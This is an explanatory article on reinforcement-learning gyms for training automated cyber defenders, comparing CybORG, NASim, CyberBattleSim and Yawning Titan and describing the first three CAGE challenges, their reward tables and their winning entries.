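# Reinforcement-learning gyms for autonomous cyber defense and the CAGE challenges

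## What is a cyber defense gym?

A cyber defense gym is a software model of a computer network in which a program practices containing an attacker. The program trains by reinforcement learning. It plays the same kind of game thousands or millions of times, receives points after every move, and learns to favor the moves that earn more. The best-known gyms are CybORG, CyberBattleSim, NASim and Yawning Titan. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions for automated defenders, have used CybORG since 2021.

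The word "gym" comes from OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gave training environments a common format. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) explains the format with a simple environment in which a cart carries an upright pole. The learning program can push the cart left or right. After each push, the gym returns four numbers describing the new state of the cart and pole, along with a reward for keeping the pole up. In a cyber gym, a network replaces the cart, and a list of defensive measures replaces the two pushes. The common format lets a subject specialist build the environment and a machine-learning specialist train programs in it without needing to know much about the subject.

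### The network and the agents

A host is a single machine on a network, such as a laptop or a server. A gym represents it as little more than a list of facts. *CybORG* (Baillie, Standen and colleagues, 2020), the first paper on the gym of that name, defines a host by its name, its network address, its operating system, the services it runs, the passwords it accepts and its value to an attacker. A subnet is a group of hosts that share a range of addresses. An organization might use subnets to separate office laptops from the servers that run machinery, allowing only a few routes between them.

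Intruders rarely gain access first to the machine they want. They typically start with an employee's account on an ordinary laptop, then use privilege escalation and lateral movement to get further. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines privilege escalation as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, such as going from a staff account to an administrator's account. In lateral movement, the intruder uses one machine to enter and control others, often passing through several hosts and accounts on the way to the target. Much of an attack in a gym alternates between these two moves, with some scanning in between to find the next host.

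A gym has up to three kinds of agents, which are programs that act on the network. The attacker (red agent) tries to compromise hosts. It may follow fixed rules (scripted) or be trained itself (learned). The defender (blue agent) can take measures such as inspecting a host, planting a fake service as a decoy, or resetting a host to a clean image (Restore). Some gyms add simulated users (green agents), which imitate ordinary staff. Their activity can set off false alerts, and the defender loses points for interrupting their work.

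### The learning loop

A game, or episode, begins with a fresh network and advances in steps. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle that almost every gym follows. At each step, every agent picks one of the actions its role allows. The gym applies these actions to the network to produce the next state, the complete record of what each host runs and who controls it. Each agent then receives an observation, a reward and a signal indicating whether the episode is over. When it is over, the gym resets the network for a new episode. The defender's score is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

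The defender never sees the network's state directly, a condition called partial observability. In CybORG, each agent gets data only on the parts of the network that its own tools could plausibly observe, and even the result of its last action can be reported as "unknown" instead of success or failure. Lohn and colleagues contrast this with chess and Go, where the board shows everything a player needs to know and none of it is false. On a network, some facts are hidden, and others may be wrong through error or deliberate deception. An alert may come from an intruder or from an employee installing a printer, and a quiet host may be clean or may be controlled by an attacker whom no sensor has detected.

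The defender learns a policy, a rule that turns each observation into a choice of action. In most recent work the policy is a neural network. No one programs a good defense into the policy, so what the defender learns depends on its rewards. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it could achieve by switching every system off. Designers therefore usually penalize the defender for disruption as well as for intrusions.

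### A three-host example

In an invented example, an office network has three hosts. A receptionist's laptop and an office server share one subnet. A control server, which runs the building's machinery, sits in a second subnet that only the office server can reach. When the episode begins, the attacker has an ordinary user account on the laptop. It is scripted to become administrator on the laptop, move to the office server, become administrator there, then move to the control server and stay.

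The rewards below are invented for this illustration and come from no actual gym.

| Event (invented values) | Points |
|---|---|
| Attacker holds the laptop at the end of a step | −1 |
| Attacker holds the office server at the end of a step | −2 |
| Attacker holds the control server at the end of a step | −10 |
| Defender restores a host | −3 |
| Defender waits | 0 |

If both sides act in the same step, the defender's action takes effect first. An attacker that has lost its last foothold needs one step to get back onto the laptop with a new phishing email, and then restarts its script. At the end of step 1, the defender receives an alert about the laptop. One defender ignores it and waits throughout, while the other restores the laptop in step 2 and then waits.

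| Step | Attacker, if the defender waits | Points | Total | Attacker, if the defender restores the laptop in step 2 | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Becomes administrator on the laptop | −1 | −1 | Becomes administrator on the laptop | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Moves to the office server | −3 | −4 | Loses the laptop | −3 | −4 |
| 3 | Becomes administrator on the office server | −3 | −7 | Returns to the laptop by phishing | −1 | −5 |
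| 4 | Moves to the control server | −13 | −20 | Becomes administrator on the laptop | −1 | −6 |
| 5 | Stays on all three hosts | −13 | −33 | Moves to the office server | −3 | −9 |

After step 2 the two defenders have the same total, because the penalty for the Restore equals the losses it has prevented so far. The Restore's 24-point benefit appears only over the next three steps. A learning defender therefore has to connect a reward with an earlier decision, which is hard when an episode has hundreds of steps and several things happen in each.

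Timing also matters. A defender that restores the laptop in step 3, one step late, loses 3 points for the restore and saves one point in each of the three remaining steps. It finishes on −33, the same score as doing nothing, because the attacker continues from the office server. Restoring the office server in step 3 would have given a total of −14, but the only alert was about the laptop.

Now suppose that the alert may be false, meaning there is no attacker. With a false alert, waiting scores 0 and restoring scores −3. If *p* is the probability that the alert is genuine, waiting loses 33*p* points on average, and restoring loses 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 1/9, so under these rewards the defender should restore the laptop whenever more than one such alert in nine is genuine. If the designer triples the penalty for a Restore to 9 points, the threshold rises to one in three,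 so the best policy changes even though the network and the attacker stay the same.

### How the defender improves

A learning defender finds the better policy by playing rather than by doing this calculation. Most defenders in this field learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy gives each available action a probability. PPO records a batch of play under the current policy and estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than expected from that position. It then adjusts the neural network to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. Reusing each batch several times reduces the simulation needed, but a few lucky games can then move the policy far from anything it has tried. To limit this risk, once an action has become about 20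 percent more or less probable than when the batch was played, PPO gives no further credit for pushing it in that direction. The updated policy then plays a new batch. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, though the second average was negative only because training went very badly on one task.

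### Why the training takes place in simulation

Training a defensive program on a working network is too risky, because a half-trained program may restore servers at random and would need a real intruder to practice against. Recorded data are a poor substitute, because a log of a past incident records only what followed from the response the staff chose, not how the attacker would have reacted to a different one. Standen and colleagues rule out fixed datasets because the defender has to learn against an adversary whose actions vary.

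The other obstacle is the number of episodes training requires, which Baillie and colleagues expected to be in the millions. They designed CybORG's simulator to handle thousands of interactions a second on one machine. Lohn and colleagues later timed the code of the winning entry in the second CAGE challenge and found that each simulated step took 3.15 milliseconds on average. That is slower than the design goal, but a million steps still take less than an hour of simulator time. On real machines, a single network scan or reinstallation can take minutes.

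In *Automated Cyber Defence*, a review of the field, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) define a simulated network as a finite state machine written in code, which means it is a set of rules and contains no real computers. They define an emulated network as a group of virtual machines connected into a working system. An emulation runs real operating systems, services and attack tools on virtual hardware.

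CybORG's designers wanted both, so they defined every action twice, once for the simulator and once for the emulator. In the simulator, an action has preconditions and effects. For example, if an attacker guesses passwords on a machine that offers remote login and has a weak password, the program updates its record of the network to give the attacker a session on that machine. In the emulator, the same action launches Metasploit, a toolkit that professional security testers use, against a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. The agent selects actions through the same interface in both, so a policy trained in the fast simulator can run in the more realistic emulator without being rewritten.

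Emulation is more realistic than simulation but much slower. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, 2023) reports that agents trained in minutes in the simulated version of a gym called CyGIL, compared with days in the emulated version. However, a policy trained in simulation may come to depend on some quirk of the simulator's rules. Standen and colleagues saw this in their first trial, which used attackers instead of defenders on a network with three hosts. They successfully trained 21 attackers in simulation, then ran each one ten times in the emulator. The attackers succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66 percent. Almost half of them succeeded every time, and four never did. One attacker that failed left out a routing step it needed to get around a firewall, probably because it had learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that was missing from the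 emulator's. Roboticists call this kind of mismatch the reality gap. The trial showed that transfer was possible on a very small network, but it didn't test whether defenders would transfer equally well.

### Who paid for the work, and why

Defense ministries provided much of the funding and most of the motivation for these gyms. CybORG came out of the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, and Baillie and colleagues wrote that they wanted to protect systems that are isolated or in contested environments, where no skilled operator may be present or able to connect remotely. A ship or a forward base, for example, cannot keep a full security team on site.

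The CAGE challenges belong to The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which the defense ministries of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share research. The TTCP working group said in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Call for Submissions* to the first challenge, in August 2021, that it wanted to attract AI researchers from outside security. A gym with the security knowledge built in would let them work on the problem without first becoming security experts.

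Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, an agency of the Ministry of Defence, has a program called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence. The laboratory funded *CybORG++* (2024), which offers a debugged version of the second CAGE environment and a lightweight alternative to it.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a program called Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE) in October 2022. Its manager, Tejas Patel, argued in the announcement (DARPA, 2022) that attackers often understand a network's weaknesses better than its defenders do, and that reinforcement learning might produce agents much more effective than current manual methods. The program page, DARPA's *CASTLE*, adds that responding to an incident can take months and that the response is often incomplete. DARPA also promised to publish datasets from the program so that outsiders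 could test defensive methods against a common standard. Vanderbilt University leads one of the projects, with a four-year grant worth $6.89 million according to a participating researcher's page, *DARPA CASTLE*. Under the program, Vanderbilt built an emulated version of the second CAGE challenge, according to a project report on SoS-VO, a security research portal.

These programs funded early-stage research. Lohn and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2023, drawing on 23 interviews with specialists in government, industry and universities, and found no autonomous cyber defense system in operational use.

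## How do the main gyms differ?

NASim, CyberBattleSim, CybORG and Yawning Titan all run the learning loop described above, but they were designed to train different agents. NASim and CyberBattleSim began as gyms for attackers, while Yawning Titan trains only defenders. CybORG can train either side, although the CAGE challenges use it for defenders. The gyms also differ in how much of a real machine they represent, which limits what an agent can learn in them.

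One move shows most of these differences. In the three-host example, the attacker went from the receptionist's laptop to the office server in one step that could not fail. In the four gyms, the same move takes from one to about six actions and may fail for different reasons.

### NASim

Jonathon Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati released NASim (Network Attack Simulator) in 2019. According to *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator's documentation!*, it is meant for rapidly testing programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

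NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* divides a scenario into two parts, the network and the penetration tester. The network part defines the subnets, the firewalls between them, and each host's address, operating system, services and processes. The tester part lists the tester's exploits, the cost of each scan, and the value of the target hosts. Neither part describes a defender. The closest things to a defense are the firewalls, which stay fixed during play, and a honeypot in one bundled scenario, a machine that exists only to trap intruders.

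To take over the office server, the attacker first scans it. In the documentation's example, a service scan deducts 1 point from the attacker's score and an operating system scan deducts 2. Suppose the server runs Windows and offers SSH, a common remote-login service. The attacker can then try an exploit that deducts 2 points and works with probability 0.6. NASim checks that the service and operating system match and that no firewall blocks the connection, then draws a random number to decide whether the exploit works. A failed attempt loses only those 2 points, so the attacker can try again, and it needs 1.7 attempts on average. A successful exploit gives the attacker ordinary user access. If the server also runs a vulnerable process, the attacker can become administrator with a process scan and a privilege escalation, which deduct 1 point each. The whole takeover deducts about 8 points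 on average, while each of the scenario's two target hosts is worth 1,000.

In NASim, the reward for each action is the value of any newly compromised host minus the action's cost. According to the documentation, an episode ends when the attacker has compromised every host that the scenario marks as sensitive. Scenario designers can set each exploit's probability of success. The version in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used defaults of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, in proportions based on the complexity ratings of the ten most common exploits of 2017.

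By default, NASim hides part of the network from the attacker, which has to scan hosts to learn what they run. However, the attacker knows every host's address from the start, while a real intruder would have to discover them. Its list of possible actions contains a separate entry for each scan and exploit on each machine. In the 2019 version, a network with 15 machines and 5 exploitable services produced 150 entries. NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* explains that typical neural networks have a fixed number of outputs, so a list that grew with each discovery would be harder to use. The developers had no plans to change this design and recommended more realistic gyms such as CybORG, whose first paper Schwartz had co-written with Baillie and colleagues.

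NASim is fast because it leaves out this detail. On one core of a laptop, the 2019 version processed about 17,000 to 126,000 actions a second, depending on the network. By comparison, a scan between two virtual machines took a quarter of a second, and an exploit took three to five seconds. NASim can still slow down training on large networks. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) rewrote the gym so that the whole training process runs on hardware accelerators such as graphics chips, and made it up to 100 times faster.

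### CyberBattleSim

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in April 2021 to study lateral movement after a break-in. It models the network as a graph of linked nodes. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), each node has a value, properties such as its operating system and software, and vulnerabilities that the scenario's designer has planted.

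The attacker can exploit a weakness on a node it already controls (a local attack), exploit one on another node (a remote attack), or connect to another node with stolen credentials. It starts out seeing only part of the graph and has to discover the rest, whereas NASim's attacker has every address from the start.

The attacker therefore has two ways to reach the office server. If the server has a remote vulnerability that gives the attacker control, one successful attack is enough. Otherwise, the attacker can use a local attack to search the laptop for a saved password, then connect to the server with it. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* that the number of possible actions grows quickly, because the attacker has to choose the right node, port and credential for a connection.

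To decide whether an exploit succeeds, CyberBattleSim checks a precondition, which is a true-or-false formula over the node's properties, and then applies a probability of success. A successful exploit may give the attacker control of the node, higher privileges, a leaked password, or the name of a machine it had not yet found. No exploit code runs. Microsoft presented this as a safeguard as well as a simplification, because nobody can use an attacker trained on such abstract actions directly against a real network. The attacker's reward depends on the value of the nodes it takes, so a database server brings a larger reward than a test machine. A perfect player can take over Microsoft's small example network in about 20 actions, while human players needed about 50 on their first attempt.

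The original defender does not learn, but an attacker can train against it. Microsoft described it as a basic program that detects attacks with fixed probabilities and reimages infected nodes, the equivalent of a Restore, over several steps. Kunz and colleagues add that it picks the node at random, and that a limit on downtime prevents it from reimaging everything at once.

Kunz and colleagues then built a defender that can learn. It can reimage a node, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. CyberBattleSim already contained the code for all these actions, but the built-in defender used only the first. The new defender sees which nodes the attacker has infected, every firewall rule, and the status of every service. It never has to judge whether an alert is genuine, which was the main difficulty for the defender in the three-host example.

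The defender's reward at each step is the attacker's last reward with the sign reversed. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that this lets a defender score well for doing nothing against an incompetent attacker. The defender also loses the game and 5,000 points if less than 60 percent of the network remains available. This penalty is very large compared with the 270 to 430 points that trained attackers typically collect in 1,500 steps. Defenders needed at least 300,000 training steps before they consistently learned to avoid it. Training produced stronger defenses, and defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker coped better with sophisticated attackers, but all the experiments used a single ten-node network.

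### CybORG

CybORG records more detail about each host than the more abstract gyms do, because its policies are also meant to run in its emulator. For each host an agent can observe, the gym may return details of network interfaces, open sessions, users, the system and running processes (*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, 2025).

The actions and rewards depend on the scenario. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes those of the second CAGE challenge, where a learned defender faces scripted attackers. An attacker without prior knowledge would need at least three steps to enter the office server: finding the addresses on its subnet, listing the server's services, and exploiting one of them. Roughly one successful exploit in four or five gives the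 attacker administrator access immediately. The rest give it an ordinary user's access, and it needs another step to escalate its privileges.

The defender acts first in every step, so it has several turns to interfere. It can place any of seven kinds of decoy on the server, and an exploit aimed at a decoy fails. Claypoole and colleagues analyzed two of the leading entries and found that decoys blocked up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker administrator access directly. If an exploit succeeds anyway, the defender can inspect the host with the Analyze action or evict the attacker with Remove, which works only while the attacker has user-level access. After an escalation, the defender needs to use Restore, which lowers its score.

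In this scenario, the defender loses points for every step in which the attacker has administrator access to a host, and loses more for more important hosts. User-level access alone carries no penalty. A break-in that immediately earns a CyberBattleSim attacker the server's value therefore doesn't affect the CybORG defender's score until the attacker gains administrator access.

CybORG's first trial trained attackers, whereas the CAGE challenges train defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) attributes this focus to the contest's purpose, which is to find strategies against several different attackers. Several programs share the name "CybORG", so a score in "CybORG" means little unless the researcher also names the version and scenario. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) found no public version that covers all four challenges, and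 no documented way to define a new scenario in the CAGE versions. A researcher who wanted to defend the three-host office network in one of those versions would have to write additional code.

### Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan comes from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022), by a team from Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute, introduced it as a deliberately simple gym. Every host is the same kind of node, with no operating system, users or services. A node has only a vulnerability score and three markers, which show whether the defender has isolated it, whether the attacker controls it, and whether the defender knows the attacker controls it.

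If the laptop and the office server share a link, the attacker picks the server and attacks. It doesn't need a scan, a password or a second action to become administrator. The chance of success depends on the attacker's skill *R* and the node's vulnerability *V*, neither of which can exceed 1:

*P* = *R*² / (*R* + 1 − *V*)

An attacker of skill 0.5 has a 25 percent chance of compromising a node of vulnerability 0.5. If the defender reduces the vulnerability to 0, the chance falls to about 17 percent. Against the most skilled attacker, the same change reduces the chance from 67 to 50 percent. Researchers can also switch the formula off so that every attack succeeds. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) set every node's vulnerability to 1 to model the strongest possible attacker, whose attacks never fail.

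The attacker moves first in each step, so the defender can respond to the loss of the server within the same step. In the second CAGE challenge, the defender has to wait until the next step. In this gym, the defender can scan for intrusions, reduce a node's vulnerability, remove the attacker, reset a node, place a decoy node, or isolate and later reconnect a node. Depending on the configuration, it sees either every compromise or only those it has detected.

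Researchers also choose the rewards. In their own experiment, Andrew and colleagues penalized the defender for each compromised node and for each action it took. The action penalty stops the defender from simply disconnecting every node. A built-in environment, defined in Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.envs.specific.nsa_node_def*, is harsher and by default deducts 500 points if the attacker takes the last safe node.

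According to the project's repository, *YAWNING TITAN*, only the defender learns, and the attackers follow preset probabilities. Andrew and colleagues argue that the gym's main benefit is its lack of detail, because researchers can try new ways of making decisions without modeling machines first. They used it to test a method based on a model of cause and effect instead of reinforcement learning. The lack of detail also limits what a defender can learn. It can learn when isolating a node is worth the disruption, but it cannot learn to recognize a malicious process, because the gym doesn't simulate processes.

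### Attack gyms and defense gyms

The table compares the gyms as their makers released them, except that the CybORG column describes the second CAGE challenge.

| | NASim | CyberBattleSim | CybORG | Yawning Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and date | Schwartz and Kurniawati, 2019 | Microsoft, 2021 | Australia's defense research organization, 2020 | Dstl, 2022 |
| What a host contains | Address, operating system, services, processes, firewall | Properties, value, services, planted vulnerabilities | Operating system, users, sessions, processes, services | Vulnerability score, isolation, compromise |
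| Attacker's actions | Scan, exploit, escalate | Local attack, remote attack, connect | Scan, exploit, escalate, disrupt a critical server | Attack a linked node |
| Defender's actions | None | Reimage a random node | Analyze, Remove, Restore, place decoys | Scan, harden, clean, reset, place decoys, isolate, reconnect |
| What the learner sees | Every address, plus scan results | Nodes and credentials found so far | Partial data on hosts, more after Analyze | All compromises or only detected ones |
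| What decides an exploit | Matching service and system, firewall, fixed probability | Formula over properties, fixed probability | Host's services and state, decoys | Attacker's skill and node's vulnerability |
| What changes the learner's score | Value of hosts taken, minus action costs | Value of nodes taken | Penalties for administrator access and Restore | Configurable penalties for compromise and actions |
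| Side meant to learn | Attacker | Attacker | Either; defender in the CAGE challenges | Defender |

Nyberg and colleagues divide the field in much the same way. They class Yawning Titan and the CAGE versions of CybORG as defense-oriented, and CyberBattleSim and NASimEmu as attack-oriented. NASimEmu adds emulation to a NASim-style simulator and lets an attacker train on several networks at once. These categories describe the interfaces the gyms provide, but researchers can still train the other side. Kunz and colleagues added a learning defender to CyberBattleSim, and Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) trained an attacker in the fourth CAGE environment for *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*. But a score from an unmodified NASim measures an attacker's performance on an undefended network, so it cannot support a claim about automated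 defense.

### CyberWheel, PrimAITE and NetSecGame

Oesch and colleagues built CyberWheel because the CAGE environments were difficult to reconfigure and lacked public emulation tools. Nyberg and colleagues describe a version in which the defender sees whether a detector on each host has raised an alert and can only add or remove decoy hosts. They also found no interface for custom attackers, but Saika, Du and Piplai trained attackers in CyberWheel for *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), so the restriction may apply only to some versions.

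PrimAITE, the Primary-level AI Training Environment, belongs to Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence program. It trains defenders and represents more of each machine than Yawning Titan does, including services, applications and files. It also simulates the background activity of ordinary users.

NetSecGame comes from the security research group Stratosphere IPS. To reach its goal, the attacker has to find services, exploit them, search for data and copy the data to another host it controls. If the defender detects an action, the attacker receives a penalty and the game ends, according to a copy of the project's description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. In CybORG, by contrast, evicting the attacker from one host does not end the episode.

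### Maintenance in 2026

Of the four main gyms, CyberBattleSim has the clearest record of recent upkeep. MeshKore's *CyberBattleSim* (2026), a software directory entry, lists repository activity on March 30, 2026. NASim is stable, but according to its page on Python's package index, *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing*, it would receive only bug fixes. Version 0.12.0 dates from May 2023. Yawning Titan appears to be dormant, as its code last changed more than a year ago according to awesome.facts.dev's *YAWNING-TITAN*. The dates for CyberBattleSim and Yawning Titan come from third-party indexes, which can lag behind the repositories.

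Researchers still use the gyms regardless of how often their code changes. In 2026, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* used Yawning Titan, Shaikh and colleagues used CybORG, and Saika and colleagues used NASim, CyberBattleSim, CyberWheel and NetSecGame.

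## What did the first three CAGE challenges test, and who won?

The first two CAGE challenges used the same factory network, which entrants had to defend with a single program. The third used a network of drones, defended by a team of programs. In each contest, the organizers released a version of CybORG and entrants submitted the code for their defenders.

| Challenge | Dates | Task | What it added | Winner |
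|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2021 to February 2022 | One defender, factory network | An extra defensive action, Misinform, from November 2021 | Mindrake |
| 2 | April to July 2022 | One defender, same network | A much longer list of defensive actions | CardiffUni |
| 3 | September 2022 to February 2023 | Several defenders, drone network | Changing links and teamwork | None named |

The dates and winners come from TTCP's contest page, except for the Misinform date, which comes from the Defence Science and Technology Group. Challenge 2 became the standard test for later research. Le and Stadler (2025) count more than 35 methods for it in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*.

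### The factory network of Challenge 2

The network has 13 machines in three subnets. The first subnet holds five user machines. The second holds three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs to keep running. Firewalls block direct connections from the first subnet to the third, so an attacker has to go through the enterprise servers. In Le and Stadler's model, an attacker who becomes administrator on a user machine discovers one enterprise server, and only one of the three enterprise servers reveals the operational server.

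Every episode starts with the attacker already in control of one user machine. The defender cannot remove the attacker from that machine, so it has to contain the intrusion.

The organizers' paper, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, lists 145 defensive actions. Two of them need no target: Sleep, which does nothing, and Monitor, which checks the whole network for activity. Each of the others applies Analyze, Remove, Restore or one of eight decoy commands to one of the 13 machines. (The paper lists eight decoy commands but counts seven elsewhere, as most later studies do.) Restore also deletes any decoys on the machine, so the defender has to spend more steps replacing them.

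After each step, the defender receives 52 bits of information, four for each machine. Two bits show whether it has detected a scan or an exploit there, and two show the attacker's estimated level of access. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, tested which bits matter by hiding some from a trained defender. Its average score against one attacker fell to −44.70 without the scan reports, about two and a half times as bad as before, and to −781.23 without the access levels.

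The challenge has three scripted attackers:

- B-line knows the layout of the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server.
- Meander knows nothing about the layout. It tries to become administrator on every machine in a subnet before moving to the next.
- Sleep never attacks, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone.

### The reward table

The defender can only lose points. At every step, the organizers' formula adds up these penalties:

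| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to a host, other than its starting machine | −0.1 per host |
| Attacker has administrator access to a server | −1 per server |
| Defender uses Restore | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |

A Restore therefore carries the same penalty as an attacker having administrator access to a server for one step, or to a user machine for ten. Remove carries no penalty but cannot evict an attacker who has administrator access.

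Le and Stadler give a slightly different table, which they worked out from the documentation, the source code and their own experiments. In it, the penalty for an operational host is 1 point instead of 0.1, and penalties start as soon as the attacker has user-level access. The example below uses the organizers' formula.

In this invented episode, the attacker takes a direct route. All its exploits succeed, and each initially gives it user-level access. The defender acts first in every step, as in the real challenge.

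| Step | Attacker | Defender | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Finds, scans and breaks into a second user machine | Monitors | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Becomes administrator there | Monitors | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5–6 | Scans and breaks into an enterprise server | Monitors | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 7 | Becomes administrator on the server | Monitors | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| 8 | Loses the server | Restores the server | −1.1 | −2.5 |
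| 9 | Breaks into the server again | Monitors | −0.1 | −2.6 |
| 10 | Fails to become administrator | Removes the attacker from the server | −0.1 | −2.7 |

The defender's mistake was to wait in step 7. If it had used Remove then, and again in step 9 after the next break-in, it would have finished on −0.7. A defender that did nothing would have finished on −4.7, but the attacker would then reach the operational server, become administrator there in step 14 and start disrupting it in step 15. The defender would lose 13.1 points per step from then on, bringing its total to −223.7 after 30 steps. CardiffUni's defender averaged −3.47 against B-line over the same number of steps.

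The size of the penalties also affects how well a defender learns, even though scaling them all equally cannot change which policy is best. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained defenders with every penalty divided by ten, then scored them on the original scale, averaging over 15 training runs. Against Meander, these defenders averaged −43.7 over 100 steps, compared with −17.0 for defenders trained on the original penalties. Multiplying every penalty by ten made almost no difference (−17.2). Against B-line, neither change had a significant effect on the final score.

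### How Mindrake's defender recognized its attacker

Mindrake, a team from the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, won Challenge 1 with a hierarchy of three policies. According to *Team Mindrake*, the Alan Turing Institute's code page for the entry, one policy specialized in B-line and another in Meander. A third policy, the selector, used the latest observation to choose which specialist should act. The team trained all three with PPO. During training, the specialists also received an extra "curiosity" reward for reaching situations whose outcome they could not yet predict, which helps when the environment gives few useful rewards.

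The selector matters because a specialist can do very badly against the wrong attacker. Foley and colleagues, who included members of Mindrake, measured this in the Challenge 2 environment with improved specialists. Over 100 steps, their best B-line specialist averaged −12.95 against B-line but −269.64 against Meander. The Meander specialist adapted much better, averaging −17.71 against Meander and −24.91 against B-line. Foley and colleagues suggest that an attacker that explores the whole network forces the defender to learn a wider range of responses.

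They also found that a learned selector of the kind used in Challenge 1 often misidentified the attacker. When it classified the attacker in the first four steps, it identified B-line 76.8 percent of the time and never identified Meander. When it did so at every step for 100 steps, it was right 30.3 percent of the time against B-line and 42.9 percent against Meander.

The team then recorded each attacker's opening moves. B-line scans one machine and tries to break into it, while Meander scans several machines first. The defender therefore treats the attacker as Meander if it scans two different machines in the first four steps, and as B-line otherwise. The defender applies this rule once, in step 4, and keeps the chosen specialist for the rest of the episode. It can wait that long because the attacker needs at least three actions to break into another machine.

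The team also built a learned version, which stores the guess that earned the best reward for each four-step sequence of observations. Both methods identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes.

Against both Meander and B-line, most of the improvement came from the new specialists rather than from better recognition. Over 100 steps against Meander, the older design averaged −47.60. New specialists with the old type of selector raised the average to between −21.21 and −19.33, depending on which B-line specialist the team used. Replacing the selector as well raised it to about −17.5.

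The defender could recognize the attacker perfectly because the contest had only two active attackers and entrants could study both. The rule has no category for an unfamiliar attacker, so if a new one scanned only one machine in its first four steps, the defender would treat it as B-line.

### How CardiffUni won Challenge 2

CardiffUni also used a hierarchy of PPO policies. Its main addition was a different way of placing decoys. Bates and colleagues explain that an ordinary PPO defender struggled to choose among the decoy commands, and might place the same decoy twice on a machine or pick one that did little to protect it.

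CardiffUni's defender combines the eight decoy commands for each machine into one, so the policy has 54 actions to learn about instead of 145. The policy chooses which machine should get a decoy, and a fixed procedure places the most effective one available. The choice of decoy, which training handled badly, is therefore based on human knowledge.

The organizers' paper does not name the teams, but CardiffUni's six published averages all fall within the ranges it reports for "Agent 1", which it labels as hierarchical PPO with a rule-based component. The paper describes the hierarchical entries as using a selector that identifies the attacker and hands control to the policy trained against that attacker, much as in Mindrake's design.

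Agent 1 had a decoy system but placed far fewer decoys than the next two entries, Agents 2 and 3, which covered the network with them. It mainly used Analyze to find the attacker and Remove to evict it before the attacker gained administrator access. It relied more on these two actions in long episodes and placed more decoys in short ones. A decoy takes one step to place and usually wastes at least two of the attacker's steps. The two approaches scored similarly, so the results did not establish a single best way to defend the network.

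### The Challenge 2 leaderboard

The organizers ran every defender against each of the three attackers in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, for a total of nine trials with 1,000 episodes each. Almost every entry scored a perfect 0 against the Sleep attacker, so the ranking depended on the other six trials.

The table gives the organizers' 95 percent confidence intervals for the 100-step episodes. The last column is the sum of the midpoints of all six intervals for each entry. Entries are listed in the organizers' order.

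| Agent | Approach | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps | Sum of six trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CardiffUni) | Hierarchical PPO with rules | −14.01 to −13.51 | −16.84 to −16.35 | −54.6 |
| 2 | Ensemble of PPO ensembles | −11.78 to −11.01 | −19.71 to −19.05 | −56.9 |
| 3 | Hierarchical PPO | −13.17 to −12.39 | −17.94 to −17.36 | −57.1 |
| 4 | Hierarchical PPO with rules | −13.26 to −12.46 | −17.89 to −17.31 | −57.3 |
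| 5 | Hierarchical PPO | −13.26 to −12.46 | −17.63 to −17.14 | −57.4 |
| 6 | PPO ensemble | −12.28 to −11.53 | −20.53 to −19.77 | −58.7 |
| 7 | PPO ensemble with beliefs | −14.95 to −14.30 | −26.83 to −23.35 | −68.9 |
| 8 | Single PPO, transfer learning | −20.00 to −19.14 | −19.05 to −18.26 | −70.1 |
| 9 | Single PPO, restricted actions | −18.95 to −16.54 | −25.14 to −23.30 | −72.2 |
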